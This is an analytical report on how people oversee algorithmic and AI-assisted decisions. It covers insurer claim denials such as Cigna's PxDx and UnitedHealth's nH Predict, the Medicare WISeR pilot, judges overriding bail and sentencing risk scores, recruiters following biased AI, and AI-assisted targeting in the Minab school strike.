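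These experiments also have limits. The participants read short descriptions, heard no expert witnesses and did not deliberate. The doctor's decision had always harmed the patient, so the results show how people judge a doctor after a bad outcome, but not how often overriding the AI leads to one. Bettelheim notes that real courts have set few precedents. According to a September 2026 opinion article that Sánchez cites, the body that handles negligence claims against the NHS in England has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

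The results suggest some remedies. Lawyers can tell juries how often the AI is wrong. Doctors can write down why they accepted or rejected its output, as the same opinion article recommends. They can also read the scan before seeing the AI's result, which cut the share of jurors against the radiologist by 22 percentage points. But in the heart-sound experiment, judging first did not improve accuracy, so a hospital that adopted this routine could win more cases without missing fewer bleeds.

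In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients, and for AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance. It has a point about who gets the blame. Johns Hopkins University researchers quoted by Bettelheim found that people consistently consider doctors more liable than AI vendors, hospitals or regulators, because the doctor appears to be in control, and this makes the doctor a moral crumple zone. But depending on its wording, a shield could further discourage independent judgement. If it covers harm that AI products cause, it protects doctors who follow bad AI advice but may not protect those who reject good advice in good faith, who are the ones facing the AI penalty.

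### What patients should be told

Telling patients that a doctor makes the final decision gives them little assurance by itself, even when it is true. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment also made the final decisions, and they mostly followed the AI when it was wrong. A clinic would inform patients better by reporting how many cancers its doctors and AI find together and how many false alarms they raise. Patients might also want to know whether anyone read their scan without seeing the AI's result. In a programme like the Swedish one, a woman could reasonably ask whether one radiologist or two read her mammogram, and why.

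Whether to tell the patient is harder to decide when the doctor and the AI disagree. If the AI flags something and the doctor dismisses it, telling the patient lets them decide whether to have another test and makes the doctor's decision easier to defend. The argument against telling them is that most flags may be false, as with the stethoscope, and that some patients will insist on tests that do them more harm than good. A sensible compromise would be to mention the disagreement, along with the false-alarm rate, when the disease is serious and the next test is simple, such as a blood test for suspected heart failure.

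## Insurance doctors who sign denials in batches

American health insurers employ doctors, called medical directors, to decide whether a treatment was medically necessary and so whether the insurer will pay for it. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Regulators expect that doctor to examine the patient's records and check the coverage policy before deciding. Traditionally, a clerk enters the claim, a nurse screens it and a medical director decides. Software can do the screening instead, flagging claims that break the insurer's rules and sending them to the doctor as proposed denials. The doctor is still in the loop, because a denial has no effect until the doctor signs it.

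A radiologist working with AI can look at the mammogram, but an insurer's medical director may see only a list of flagged claims and a button to sign them. If the director signs everything on the list, the review only adds a doctor's name to the letter the patient receives.

### Cigna's PxDx

In the autumn of 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had persistent bone pain, and a blood test confirmed his doctor's suspicion that he lacked vitamin D. His insurer, Cigna, refused to pay the $350 bill because it said the test was "not medically necessary". In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum used internal records and interviews with former employees to describe how Cigna made such decisions. The medical director who signed van Terheyden's letter had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

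Cigna called the system PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The company had listed the illnesses for which it considered each test or procedure acceptable. A program compared claims with the list and turned down those whose procedure and diagnosis did not match. Medical directors then signed the denials electronically, in batches, without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor told the reporters, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

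Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 of them. The table compares the time the work took at that pace with the time it would have taken at five minutes a claim, a modest allowance for opening and reading a file.

| Time per claim | All 300,000 claims | One doctor's 121,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
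| 1.2 seconds | 100 hours | about 40 hours |
| 5 minutes | 25,000 hours | about 10,000 hours |

If doctors had spent five minutes reviewing each claim, Cigna would have needed more than 70 of them working full time for the two months. The doctor with 121,000 claims would have needed about five years to review them.

The failure therefore lay in how Cigna organised the work. Former employees said medical directors saw no patient records, so even a rested, careful director could not have known about van Terheyden's bone pain. In approval fatigue, by contrast, people stop examining requests they could have examined. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases.

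The speed made the denials profitable. Former executives said that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Its staff estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. A real review of each claim could easily have cost more than that. Cigna added the test, although it acknowledged in a presentation that the denials would "create a negative customer experience".

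Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built PxDx, defended it as a cheap way to find claims that Cigna already had a right to deny. He said that manually reviewing each rejection would be an "administrative hassle" and add to the cost of medicine. This is reasonable if the list is right, because when a rule completely settles a case, a doctor who rereads it adds only expense. But medical necessity often depends on facts that are not in the billing codes, such as a patient's symptoms. And if Cigna thought that the list alone could settle these claims, it could have told patients that a program had applied a rule, and defended the rule. Instead, it sent them a doctor's signature, which suggested that a doctor had considered their case.

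Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but it declined to give details. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, doubted this explanation because Cigna had paid these claims before PxDx and then stopped. Cigna also pointed out that the reviews happen after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of them. That's a fair distinction, but a patient who gets an unexpected bill may well hesitate to have the next test.

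Patients sued Cigna in California, and a judge dismissed some of their claims. Cigna (2025) then denied in its answer to the complaint that PxDx is an "algorithm". Two named plaintiffs were still pursuing the case in August 2026, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

It is hard to say how much blame the doctors who signed deserve. Like overseers in a moral crumple zone, they could not have spotted a wrong denial without the patient's records. But such overseers typically try to oversee and fail, whereas these doctors must have known that they were not reviewing anything. It is fair to hold them responsible for signing judgements that nobody had made. More of the responsibility belongs to the executives who designed the process and to the company lawyers who, according to one of those executives, said it was OK.

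### nH Predict and the Lokken lawsuit

The PxDx denials were for treatment that patients had already received. When an insurer stops paying during treatment, the patient must either leave or pay for the rest. Gene Lokken, an elderly man in Wisconsin, went into hospital in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle. He had a Medicare Advantage plan, a private alternative to Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers older people. His insurer, UnitedHealth, later stopped covering his care. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group confirms that he appealed and that it did not cover the services he received after the denial.

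Lokken has since died, and his estate and other patients are suing UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth over a program called nH Predict. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the program predicts how long a patient should need care by comparing the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients. It also alleges that UnitedHealth set its staff a target of keeping nursing-home stays within 1% of the predicted length, and disciplined or fired people who deviated. For a single 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours. If this is true, staff had almost no freedom to depart from the prediction.

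UnitedHealth denies this. Its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes two kinds of reviewer. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, can approve care but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, all physicians, who review each patient's clinical information and decide without relying on nH Predict. The company says the program helps staff and families plan for the patient's discharge.

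In principle this is a much better arrangement than PxDx, since the doctor has the patient's information and takes only the doubtful cases. But UnitedHealth acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates for reviewing whether a patient still needs care. A prediction the doctor never sees might therefore affect when a case reaches them, and an earlier review gives the insurer an earlier opportunity to stop paying. UnitedHealth replies that coordinators set the schedule by their own clinical judgement and that federal rules require periodic assessments anyway. Measuring the program's influence would require comparing the predicted discharge dates with the dates of the denials.

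Some circumstantial evidence supports the plaintiffs. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the insurer began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures as well as the program, so the increase can't be attributed to nH Predict alone. The increase also doesn't show how many of the extra denials were wrong.

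In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith that goes with a contract. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the patients can sue over whether the company kept that promise. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how it developed and used nH Predict, how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the program, and how it evaluated and disciplined the staff involved. It did not have to disclose the source code.

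No court has yet decided whether nH Predict replaced doctors, and the case isn't yet a certified class action. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for certification and set the trial-ready date for about December 2027. In its September *Minute Entry* (2026), the court extended one deadline and asked the parties to propose changes to others, so these dates may change.

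### Does nH Predict have a 90% error rate?

The best-known claim in the lawsuit is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) describes posts that still presented it as breaking news in September 2026. The plaintiffs base the figure on their belief that more than 90% of denials "are reversed" through internal appeals or before federal administrative judges. UnitedHealth responds that the figure seems to come from data on the whole Medicare Advantage market. Even if the figure were specific to UnitedHealth, it would describe only the denials that patients appealed.

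Let *a* be the share of denials that patients appeal, and *r* the share of those appeals that succeed. Assume for now that every appeal is decided correctly. The share of all denials that were wrong then lies between *a·r*, if every unappealed denial was correct, and 1 − *a*(1 − *r*), if every unappealed denial was wrong.

The plaintiffs say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 100,000 denials, that means 200 appeals, of which 180 succeed and 20 fail. Nobody has checked the other 99,800, so the true error rate could be anything from 0.18% to 99.98%. The 0.2% figure also comes from a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which are a different kind of insurance from Medicare Advantage.

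Patients probably appeal more often when they have a strong case, which would make 90% an overestimate for denials as a whole. But some patients with equally strong cases are too ill to appeal or have nobody to help them. Appeal reviewers can also make mistakes. When van Terheyden first appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. A successful appeal may also rest on documents that the first reviewer never had, in which case the denial was wrong but the reviewer may not have been careless.

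The 90% figure is still worrying, because if nine in ten appeals really do succeed, the insurer's first review is failing badly in the cases outsiders examine. Only an independent audit of a random sample of denials, appealed or not, would give the overall error rate.

### Who has to appeal

Appeals are supposed to correct mistakes, but they put the work on the patient, who is least able to do it. Even Van Terheyden, a physician, needed an outside reviewer to overturn Cigna's decision, seven months after the test. A Medicare Advantage patient may face up to five stages of appeal, ending with a hearing before the Medicare Appeals Council, while recovering from a stroke or a broken hip. The plaintiffs in the Lokken case also allege that UnitedHealth asks for new medical records as soon as a patient wins, so that it can start the process again. UnitedHealth denies this too.

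Low appeal rates also make wrong denials profitable. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Even if all of those appeals succeeded, Cigna would keep 95% of the money, less the cost of handling the appeals. It would have little financial reason to make its denials more accurate, because it would mostly be paying to find claims it then had to cover. This doesn't prove that a particular denial was made in bad faith, but it does mean that an insurer can't treat patients' silence as evidence that its decisions are right.

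### California's SB 1120

California enacted SB 1120 in September 2024, after the state Senate passed it 37–0. According to DLA Piper's *California implements new AI and software regulations for insurers* (2024), only a licensed physician or other licensed health professional may now decide whether care is medically necessary. The law covers reviews before, during and after treatment, so it applies to a system like PxDx even if the system reviews claims only after treatment.

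Requiring a licensed professional changed little. The summary of existing law in the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) already describes reviews in which a competent licensed professional approves or denies requests, and PxDx used doctors too. SB 1120's more useful requirement is that the professional consider the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds. The law sets no minimum time, though, so enforcement depends on regulators obtaining records that show whether the doctor opened the file and for how long. European regulators face the same problem when they judge whether a person's involvement in a decision is meaningful.

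SB 1120 may not help patients like Lokken. The court dismissed most of their claims because federal law overrides state law on Medicare Advantage, and a state rule on how those plans make decisions could well be overridden too.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

The federal government has introduced AI-assisted review into traditional Medicare, which had rarely required approval before treatment. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, launched a six-year pilot called WISeR in January 2026. Doctors in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington now need advance approval to be sure that Medicare will pay for certain procedures, including steroid injections and some back surgery. Private technology companies review the requests and may use AI to do so.

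*AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes two safeguards. A human clinician must review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. But the companies' pay is calculated from requests that did not lead to a paid claim, so the clinicians who are supposed to catch wrong denials work for businesses that profit from them.

The appeal rules weaken the second safeguard. DLA Piper (2026) points out that an appeal is possible only after the doctor has performed the procedure and submitted a claim, so somebody has to risk the full cost first. If a patient gives up on the procedure after a refusal, there is nothing to appeal, and the company faces no penalty even if the refusal was wrong.

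Between January and March, early in the pilot, CMS sent four of the six companies letters about backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of denials. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained these letters and other records by suing the agency. Writing for the group in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) says the records show widespread delays and include reports of harm to patients. The group opposes how CMS has run the pilot, and individual reports can't show how common the harm is, but the letters came from the agency that hired the companies.

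In Texas, reviewers approved about 62% of requests on first submission and 84% after review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. If both figures describe the same requests, more than half of the requests not approved at first were approved later. Some of these probably just lacked a document, but the patients still faced a delay.

WISeR has reduced the number of targeted procedures. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett of the first six months. Epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% in the pilot states compared with other states, and the other targeted services fell by about 20%. Services outside the pilot did not change significantly. The data included patients who weren't on Medicare and didn't need approval, so the fall among Medicare patients may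 have been larger.

CMS chose these procedures because it considers them overused, and a patient who avoids a useless back operation is better off. But the study counted procedures and did not identify which patients went without them. The 20% fall could come from clinicians correctly refusing unnecessary treatment, or from doctors giving up on the paperwork for patients who needed the procedure. CMS could tell these apart by having independent doctors examine a random sample of refused and abandoned requests, and by tracking how those patients fared.

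## Judges and recruiters who can overrule a score

Many American judges receive a risk score for each defendant and frequently overrule it, unlike the insurance doctors who signed whatever was on their list. Researchers can therefore study whether the judges' overrides improve on the score.

A *risk score* ranks defendants by how likely they are to do something the court wants to prevent. A pretrial score predicts whether a defendant released before trial will miss a court date or be arrested again. A sentencing score predicts whether a convicted person will reoffend. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) describes almost all of these tools as weighted checklists. Developers search old court records for facts that correlate with reoffending, such as age and prior convictions, and assign points to each. The tool adds up a defendant's points and uses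 cut-offs to convert the total into a category such as "low risk". The state or county attaches a recommended action to each category.

A judge may see very little of a defendant's risk assessment. In Virginia, the cover page of a low-risk defendant's file has a ticked box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The judge has to turn the pages to find the actual score, which comes with no estimate of the chance of reoffending.

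### How to tell whether an override was right

A court finds out whether a defendant comes back for trial only if the judge releases that person. Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released, so the right answer is missing in their cases and the arithmetic of review can't be applied directly. This is called the *selection problem*.

Judges also differ in strictness. A judge who releases only the safest tenth of defendants will see little misconduct, even with mediocre judgement about the rest. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, the comparison is with releasing the 80% who have the lowest scores. Let *J* be the share of the judge's released defendants who miss court or are arrested again, and *A* the share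 who would do so in the algorithm's group. The effect of the judge's discretion is

Δ = *J* − *A*.

If Δ is positive, the judge's choices led to more misconduct than following the score would have. A judge who is stricter than the algorithm but ranks defendants in the same order has a Δ of zero.

Court records give *J* but not *A*, because real judges detained some of the people in the algorithm's group. To estimate *A*, Angelova and colleagues relied on the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so all judges saw a similar mix of defendants. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain score, judges who release 80% see misconduct from 10% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see 12%. Extending this trend to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimate of 14% for *A*. Without the rota, the researchers could only have assumed the best or the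 worst about every detained person, and the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

### Bail judges in one city

The study covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. The algorithm recommended detaining about 160 of every 1,000 defendants. The judges released roughly 86 of those and detained about 100 others, some of whom were in jail because they couldn't pay bail. The judges therefore detained about as many people as the algorithm recommended, but the algorithm had recommended releasing more than half of the people they detained.

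On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher under the judges' decisions than under the algorithm at the same release rate. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker ones, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so override rates did not indicate a judge's skill here. The two groups had similar experience and politics, although the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The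 weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated cases. After hearing that another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they released fewer people in the following work periods, with a drop of up to about 12 percentage points, according to a chart in the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

This is good evidence that most judges in this court made predictions worse by overriding, and that a skilled judge with an algorithm can beat the algorithm alone. But the estimates for individual judges are too noisy for the court to know which ones to trust. The study also counts every new arrest as misconduct, whether or not the person was guilty. The judges usually made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and generally lasted less than five minutes, so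 the study mainly tested decisions based on paperwork. Judges who questioned defendants might do better, or they might react to more irrelevant details.

Public pressure doesn't seem to improve judges' decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), just before a re-election vote, judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain defendants. They returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

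### Young offenders in Virginia

The only legal aim of bail judges in that city is to release as many people as they can while limiting misconduct. A sentencing judge may also consider how much punishment a person deserves, so a judge who ignores the score when sentencing hasn't necessarily predicted badly.

Virginia introduced its risk score statewide in 2002 for people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences. It aimed to keep the lowest-risk quarter out of jail or prison, or at least to shorten their time there. Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off, who were otherwise nearly alike. Those who just qualified for a recommendation for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The score clearly influenced judges, but they diverted fewer than half of the people it recommended.

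Stevenson and Doleac measured the effect of the whole policy by comparing eligible and ineligible defendants before and after it began. The overall incarceration rate did not change, and they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason is that judges were lenient with young defendants, who get high scores because young people reoffend more. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. The policy still raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and the length of their sentences by 12%. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the increases were 15 points and 53%.

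Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude in the published version that strictly following the score would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young people. Their study shows that judges were pursuing aims other than prediction, but it can't show that those aims were right. It also can't fully separate the influence of judges from that of prosecutors, who negotiate many of the sentences. The score may not have deserved much deference anyway, since even under ideal conditions the researchers' own predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending.

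A later study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions is more favourable to the score. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports that about 14% of offenders reoffended when the judge followed a recommendation for alternative punishment, and about 26% when the judge jailed them instead. Yi-Jen Ho, the lead author, concludes that following the recommendations reduces reoffending. But this comparison is subject to the selection problem. If judges jailed the people they correctly thought were riskier, the gap would be evidence for their overrides. It is also hard to attribute the gap to jail, since Stevenson and Doleac found that incarceration in Virginia reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing.

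More troublingly, Ho found that judges declined to follow lenient recommendations more often for Black offenders, whose jail terms averaged a month longer than those of similar white offenders. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the policy widened racial gaps statewide, but gaps did grow in the courts that responded most to the score. Judges there were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

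### Kentucky's unequal leniency

Kentucky judges already had risk scores when a June 2011 law added a recommendation not to require money bail for defendants with low or moderate scores. Because the scores stayed the same, Albright (2024) could study the effect of the recommendation itself in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. Albright compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk cases, which got no such recommendation, before and after the law took effect.

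The data covered 142,089 cases. Before the law, about 30% of both white and Black defendants avoided money bail. The recommendation raised that share by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants, after controlling for their exact risk scores.

Most of the racial difference came from differences between judges. When Albright allowed for each judge responding to the law in their own way, the gap shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less often. That doesn't help a Black defendant who had to find the money for bail, but it means that training judges to treat the defendants in their own courtrooms alike would leave most of the gap in place.

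Albright's comparison doesn't show whether the extra leniency was wise, or why judges with more Black defendants showed less of it. The law also required judges to consider the scores, which some had previously ignored, and this may explain part of the increase. Albright (2025), a revised version, corrects for this and estimates that the recommendation alone made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. The revision no longer has a section on race, so the racial figures come from the earlier draft.

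Albright thinks a recommendation mattered to judges who already had the score because it protected them from blame. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with the legislature that wrote it. Mock jurors were similarly easier on radiologists who agreed with an AI. Virginia judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than detaining someone who would have been harmless. Protection from blame can therefore give judges less reason to avoid releasing people. Virginia's separate score for sex offenders could only lengthen the recommended sentences, yet average sentences for rape fell after the state introduced it, perhaps because a low score made leniency safer for judges.

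### Do recruiters correct a biased AI?

Employers face the selection problem too, because they never see how a rejected applicant would have done the job. Experimenters can avoid it by measuring applicants' performance beforehand or by inventing equally good applicants.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre took the first approach. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as applicants. They measured the applicants' job performance with a timed addition task, and their creditworthiness with a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The researchers then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose between applicants in 12 pairs, and paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants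 had done.

Of these professionals, 460 worked alone and 474 had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The other 477 had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told this group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

Neither AI had much influence on any one choice. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, the professionals picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the fair AI no more than the generic one. They also earned no more than colleagues without AI, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. Yet both AIs noticeably affected discrimination. Professionals without AI slightly favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination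 against Italians, and the fair AI did not remove bias by nationality.

Gaudeul and colleagues describe the professionals as averse to algorithms rather than too trusting, and conclude that human oversight may not prevent discrimination. That conclusion is correct, but the professionals probably reduced the generic AI's bias, since following it every time would have favoured men much more. An employer that already uses a biased AI may therefore see an improvement from adding a reviewer, while adding the AI to an existing team of recruiters may make things worse.

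In an American experiment, people followed the AI far more closely. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,526 hiring decisions by 528 participants recruited online, for 16 occupations from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. For each job, participants had four minutes to pick three of five candidates. Two qualified candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was clearly unqualified, so anyone who avoided the fifth had to pick more from one group than the other. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations and based the "moderate" bias on how real language models had ranked similar CVs. The results for the high-status jobs were as follows.

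| AI recommendations | Share of recommendations favouring white candidates | Chance that participants chose mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

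When the AI was moderately biased, participants reproduced its preferences almost exactly. Even those who rated the recommendations poor shifted their choices by about 45 percentage points when the AI strongly favoured non-white candidates. Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were about 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against the stereotype, but comparisons between specific groups were not statistically significant.

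The candidates were about equally qualified, which probably explains much of why participants followed the AI. A participant with no reason to prefer one good CV to another loses nothing by following the AI's recommendation. Each participant also saw only three sets of recommendations, too few to notice a moderate bias. The professionals in Europe judged applicants who really differed, had money at stake and received a warning. But real recruiters often face several similar CVs and have little time, and each may see too few of an AI's recommendations to spot a pattern. If they follow a score this closely, the score is nearly the decision, a possibility that the EU's top court took seriously in its SCHUFA ruling on credit scores.

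Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that few studies compare the fairness of people, AI and the two together in hiring. Accuracy has been studied more. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and co-authors, which pooled the results of many experiments, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. In the bail study, too, most judges who could overrule the algorithm did worse than the algorithm alone. But a tenth of them did better, so an average over many tasks doesn't settle what one court or employer should do. The better of the two is also a demanding standard, and an organisation may not know beforehand which one is better. Advice can still help compared with people working alone. *Man and machine* (2026) describes a laboratory study by Green and Chen in which people who saw an algorithm's advice made better predictions than people who didn't, though worse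 ones than the algorithm.

### Discretion against consistency

One reason to let judges overrule a score is that it handles some facts badly. The Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018) describes an analysis that attributed about 60% of the violence score from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, to age. An 18-year-old can therefore be rated "high risk" largely for being 18, though many judges would consider youth a reason for mercy. A judge who doesn't know how the score works may take it as evidence of a dangerous character and punish the defendant for being young.

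Scores can also misrepresent a person's circumstances. The Intercept (2020) describes Campbell, a 29-year-old Kentucky man whose record included theft and drug charges but no violence. He lived in the house where police arrested him but had no official local address, which contributed to a moderate risk rating. The judge set bail at $15,000. "I felt like I was being convicted before even being convicted," he said. A judge with discretion could have asked where he lived and discounted that part of the rating, but discretion doesn't guarantee that a judge will ask.

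The case against discretion is that people can reintroduce bias when they overrule the software's recommendations. In Kentucky, Albright calculated that if judges had followed the recommendations exactly, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because they had higher scores on average. The actual gap was 9.3 points. An audit of the software would have found only the smaller gap, because the software gave everyone with the same score the same recommendation.

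Inconsistent decisions can be unlawful even without racial bias. *Judging Risk* recounts a case from Harris County, Texas, where judges departed from officials' release recommendations as much as 66% of the time. A federal appeals court agreed that the county's bail system violated due process because decisions were arbitrary in practice. But applying a score consistently can still be unfair if the score itself is. Most scores count prior convictions, which partly reflect where police patrol and whom prosecutors charge, and a judge who applies the score faithfully passes those differences on.

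Courts have also made judges' discretion a condition of using scores. According to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed risk scores in sentencing because judges remain free to decide how much weight to give them. If a legislature made the scores binding in response to the bail study, it would remove the courts' reason for allowing them.

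Defenders of discretion also reply that a court owes a defendant more than accuracy. A person who may lose their liberty should be able to tell their side to someone who can change the outcome, and to hear reasons from someone who must answer for them. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, similarly argues that fairness includes accountability and empathy as well as freedom from discrimination. Even an accurate score can't provide a hearing, accountability or empathy.

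I find this reply convincing as a reason for hearings, but much less so as a defence of how the bail judges worked.

They usually decided before the hearing and typically asked the defendant no questions. Defendants in that court were subject to errors of human judgement but received little of the attention that is supposed to justify accepting those errors.

One partial remedy is to require written reasons when a judge is harsher than the recommendation. Virginia already requires them for any sentence outside its guidelines, but having to justify mercy in writing could discourage it, especially before an election. A rule limited to harsh overrides would have covered the cases of about 100 of every 1,000 people, whom the bail judges detained against the algorithm's advice, and those of the Kentucky defendants who had to pay bail despite a lenient recommendation, but not the Virginia cases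 in which judges showed more mercy to white defendants than to Black defendants with the same high scores. To find that kind of bias, a court has to compare all its final decisions, including the lenient ones, by race and score.

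## The Minab school strike and AI-assisted target selection

A military officer who approves targets usually knows a building only through other people's records, whereas a bail judge who doubts a risk score can question the defendant. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. US military records still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces.

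A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*. Iranian state media put the toll at 168, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, and an early account in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put it at 175 or more.

### From a database to a strike

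The US military uses the term *deliberate target* for a fixed site that it selects before an operation. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) and *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* (The Decoder) describe the steps from a database entry to a missile strike.

1. Intelligence analysts record the site and its function in a central database. The current one, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.
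2. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, puts the site on a standing target list that military lawyers examine. They would remove a site they knew to be a school.
3. Analysts may check whether the intelligence behind the entry is still accurate. This step, called target vetting, is optional.
4. One or two days before the strike, reviewers look at the target again. If something seems odd, they can have software compare old and new satellite images.
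5. A commander decides whether to strike, and must distinguish military objects from civilian ones.

A person is therefore in the loop, because nobody fires until the commander approves.

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 and trained software to recognise people and vehicles in drone footage. The related Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence in a single program. Albergotti explains that it can suggest targets and help staff rank them and choose munitions, which cuts planning from hours or days to minutes. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials told reporters the Pentagon relied on the system in Iran to identify the most important targets.

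Accounts conflict on what Anthropic's language model Claude did inside Maven. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. Either way, the system depends on records like those in MIDB for information about what a building is used for.

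### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building once stood inside the perimeter of an IRGC naval compound. Satellite images show that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis that Livingstone (2026) cites in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*. The school had its own website and was active on social media.

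An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times report, adds that staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry.

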